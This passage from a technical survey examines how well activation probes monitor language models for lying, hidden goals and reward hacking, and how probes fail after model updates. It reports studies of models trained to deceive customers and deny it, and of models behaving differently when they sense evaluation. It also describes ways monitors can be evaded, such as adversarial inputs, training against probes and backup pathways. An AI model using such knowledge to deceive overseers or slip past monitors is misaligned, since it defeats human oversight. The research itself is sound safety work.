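More training data helped throughout the tested range, from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Each smaller set drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment did not test whether adding more families would help.

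Probes also worked much better on larger models. Changing the wording of the inserted question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A poor result on a small model may therefore be weak evidence about a large one. Probe design still mattered in the largest agent tested, Kimi K3, where probes that combined many tokens reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes.

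A probe's performance can depend on the context as much as on the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while keeping its behaviour towards free users close to the original model's. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe detected 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no better than flagging answers at random.

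One suggested explanation is that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. In that case its denial is not knowingly false, and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal. Across all eight models with hidden goals, the probe had no advantage over self-report, with a median AUROC of 0.908 against 0.913.

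### Readouts of a situation and predictions of an action

A readout may track a condition that makes misbehaviour more likely rather than the misbehaviour itself. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examines this in reward hacking, where a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its agents played a household game and shopped in a simulated store, in versions that allowed such exploits. An agent with a high reward-hacking readout did not necessarily choose an exploit as its next action. Adding the agent's uncertainty about its next token and information about the decision it faced improved predictions.

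This kind of monitor can fail in a new setting even if the readout works as before. Suppose a probe perfectly detects when an agent is inclined to cheat, and the agent cheats whenever it is inclined to and has an opportunity. If half of the steps in the test environment offer an opportunity but only 5% of steps in deployment do, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 50% to 5%. A monitor that also checked for an opportunity would be right in both settings.

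*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports three negative results on predicting misaligned actions before they happen. Fomin, David and LeVi tested a direction between a coding model and its fine-tuned version, probes at the last token of unsafe text inserted into a model's reply, and emotion vectors in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. They think such readouts describe the situation, not the coming action.

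A readout taken at the prompt's last token, before the model starts to write, can at best estimate how often the model will misbehave on that prompt. It can't identify the replies in which the model misbehaves, because the activation at that token is the same for every reply sampled from the prompt. To test whether a probe can anticipate an action, it is better to compare readouts taken later, during replies that begin in the same situation and end in different actions.

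A probe might learn to recognise when the model is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns in automated safety tests, but in only about 0.3% of its turns in internal coding sessions. Some of this gap may come from the higher stakes in the safety tests. A developer who takes all harmless examples from coding sessions and all harmful ones from safety tests could therefore end up with a probe that detects testing. In an earlier version of the model, suppressing directions related to awareness of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

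### When the model itself changes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their results across model sizes don't show whether a probe still works after its own model is updated. For example, further training can add the same vector to every activation. All scores then shift by the same amount, as they do under steering, so their ranking stays the same, but the old threshold may no longer work.

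Training can also change the direction that represents the property. If the noise is equal in all directions and the new direction is at an angle θ to the old one, d-prime along the old probe falls to cos θ times its original value. At 60 degrees, the d-prime of 2.90 in the worked example falls to 1.45 and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.85. At 90 degrees, the old probe performs at chance, though a new probe could still reach 0.98.

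The later layers may also start to use a direction differently. The readout can then work as before while steering along the direction has a new effect. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its pretrained version, it found that the causal effects of individual sparse-autoencoder features had often changed during post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This made it difficult to explain changes in behaviour by a feature becoming more or less active.

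Anthropic's observation makes comparisons between model versions harder to interpret. For example, directions related to rigour were more active after post-training than before on the same texts. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with a model that has learned to deliberate before acting, but a change in what those directions represent could also raise their readouts. Measuring how well they separate clearly rigorous texts from careless ones in both versions would help to tell these explanations apart. The observation doesn't show that monitors became less accurate, because it is about what features do to behaviour and gives no rate of change.

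After updating a model, a developer should run the old probe on labelled transcripts, both stored ones and new ones from the updated model. The stored transcripts keep the text constant, so any change in the scores comes from the change in the model's weights. The new transcripts show how well the monitor will work in use, since the updated model may misbehave in ways the stored ones don't cover. If the old probe does worse, fitting a new probe to part of the data and testing it on the rest helps to locate the problem.

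| Result after the update | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe ranks well, but harmless scores have moved | The threshold is out of place | Reset it on new harmless examples |
| The old probe ranks badly and the new one ranks well | The property lies along another direction | Replace the probe and set a new threshold |
| Both probes rank badly | A linear probe can no longer read the property there, or the labels no longer fit the behaviour | Try other layers, check the labels or use another kind of monitor |
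| The old probe and its threshold still work, but steering has a different effect | Later layers use the direction differently | Keep the alarm and retest any intervention |

Without the stored transcripts, a developer who saw worse scores couldn't tell whether the probe had stopped working or the model had started to misbehave in a new way. The checks are worth repeating after every round of training, since even a short round can change the activations. A probe can also become less reliable when the model is trained against it or when an adversary searches for inputs that evade it.

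### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a probe needs evidence from steering or removal before it can serve as a monitor. In an informal 2026 write-up, one independent researcher argued that it does, after finding directions that detected and steered refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but did not reduce the behaviour when removed. Such a probe may track a confound while its AUROC stays high. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that researchers overinterpret misaligned behaviour because they run too few causal interventions, and that decisions about deployment and regulation need stronger evidence.

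Their argument is convincing for claims about why a model misbehaves, but a monitor's readout only has to accompany the behaviour. A probe that detects an instruction to lie is a good lie detector as long as models lie when, and only when, they are told to, even if removing the probe's direction changes nothing. It fails when a model lies without being told to.

Causal evidence is useful for monitoring only if it helps predict when a readout will stop tracking its target. It might help if probes that detect part of the process that produces a lie keep working regardless of what prompted the lie, while probes that detect a trace of the prompt fail when the prompt changes.

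However, a causal role doesn't guarantee that the link will hold. Jayabahu's probes, which were fitted on ally data, failed as truth detectors once the model lied to rivals. They seemed to track the upcoming answer, and the model presumably uses that information to write it. A monitor could also miss cases where the model uses a backup pathway, even if a removal test showed that the model needed the direction on the original data.

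Conversely, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes transferred from conversations to agents, although there was no evidence that the models use what the probes read. A monitor can therefore generalise even when no causal evidence supports it, though such evidence might still help in choosing between probes.

Researchers could test whether probes with larger causal effects hold up better on new data and changed models. They could take many probes with similar AUROCs on familiar data, measure how much removing each probe's direction changes the model's behaviour, and then run all the probes on held-out datasets and later versions of the model. If the probes with larger causal effects lose less accuracy, causal evidence is worth collecting for monitors; otherwise, researchers would do better to collect more varied test data.

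Until someone has done this, a causal test is most useful for suggesting which shift to try next. For example, if removing a probe's direction leaves a model's lies unchanged, the probe may be detecting something in the prompt, and the developer should test it on lies that no prompt asked for. That test gives better evidence about the monitor than the removal did. For misbehaviour that nobody can yet produce in a test, causal evidence may be one of the few reasons to expect a monitor to work. Developers would then need to repeat the causal test for each version of the model, because training can change the causal effects too.
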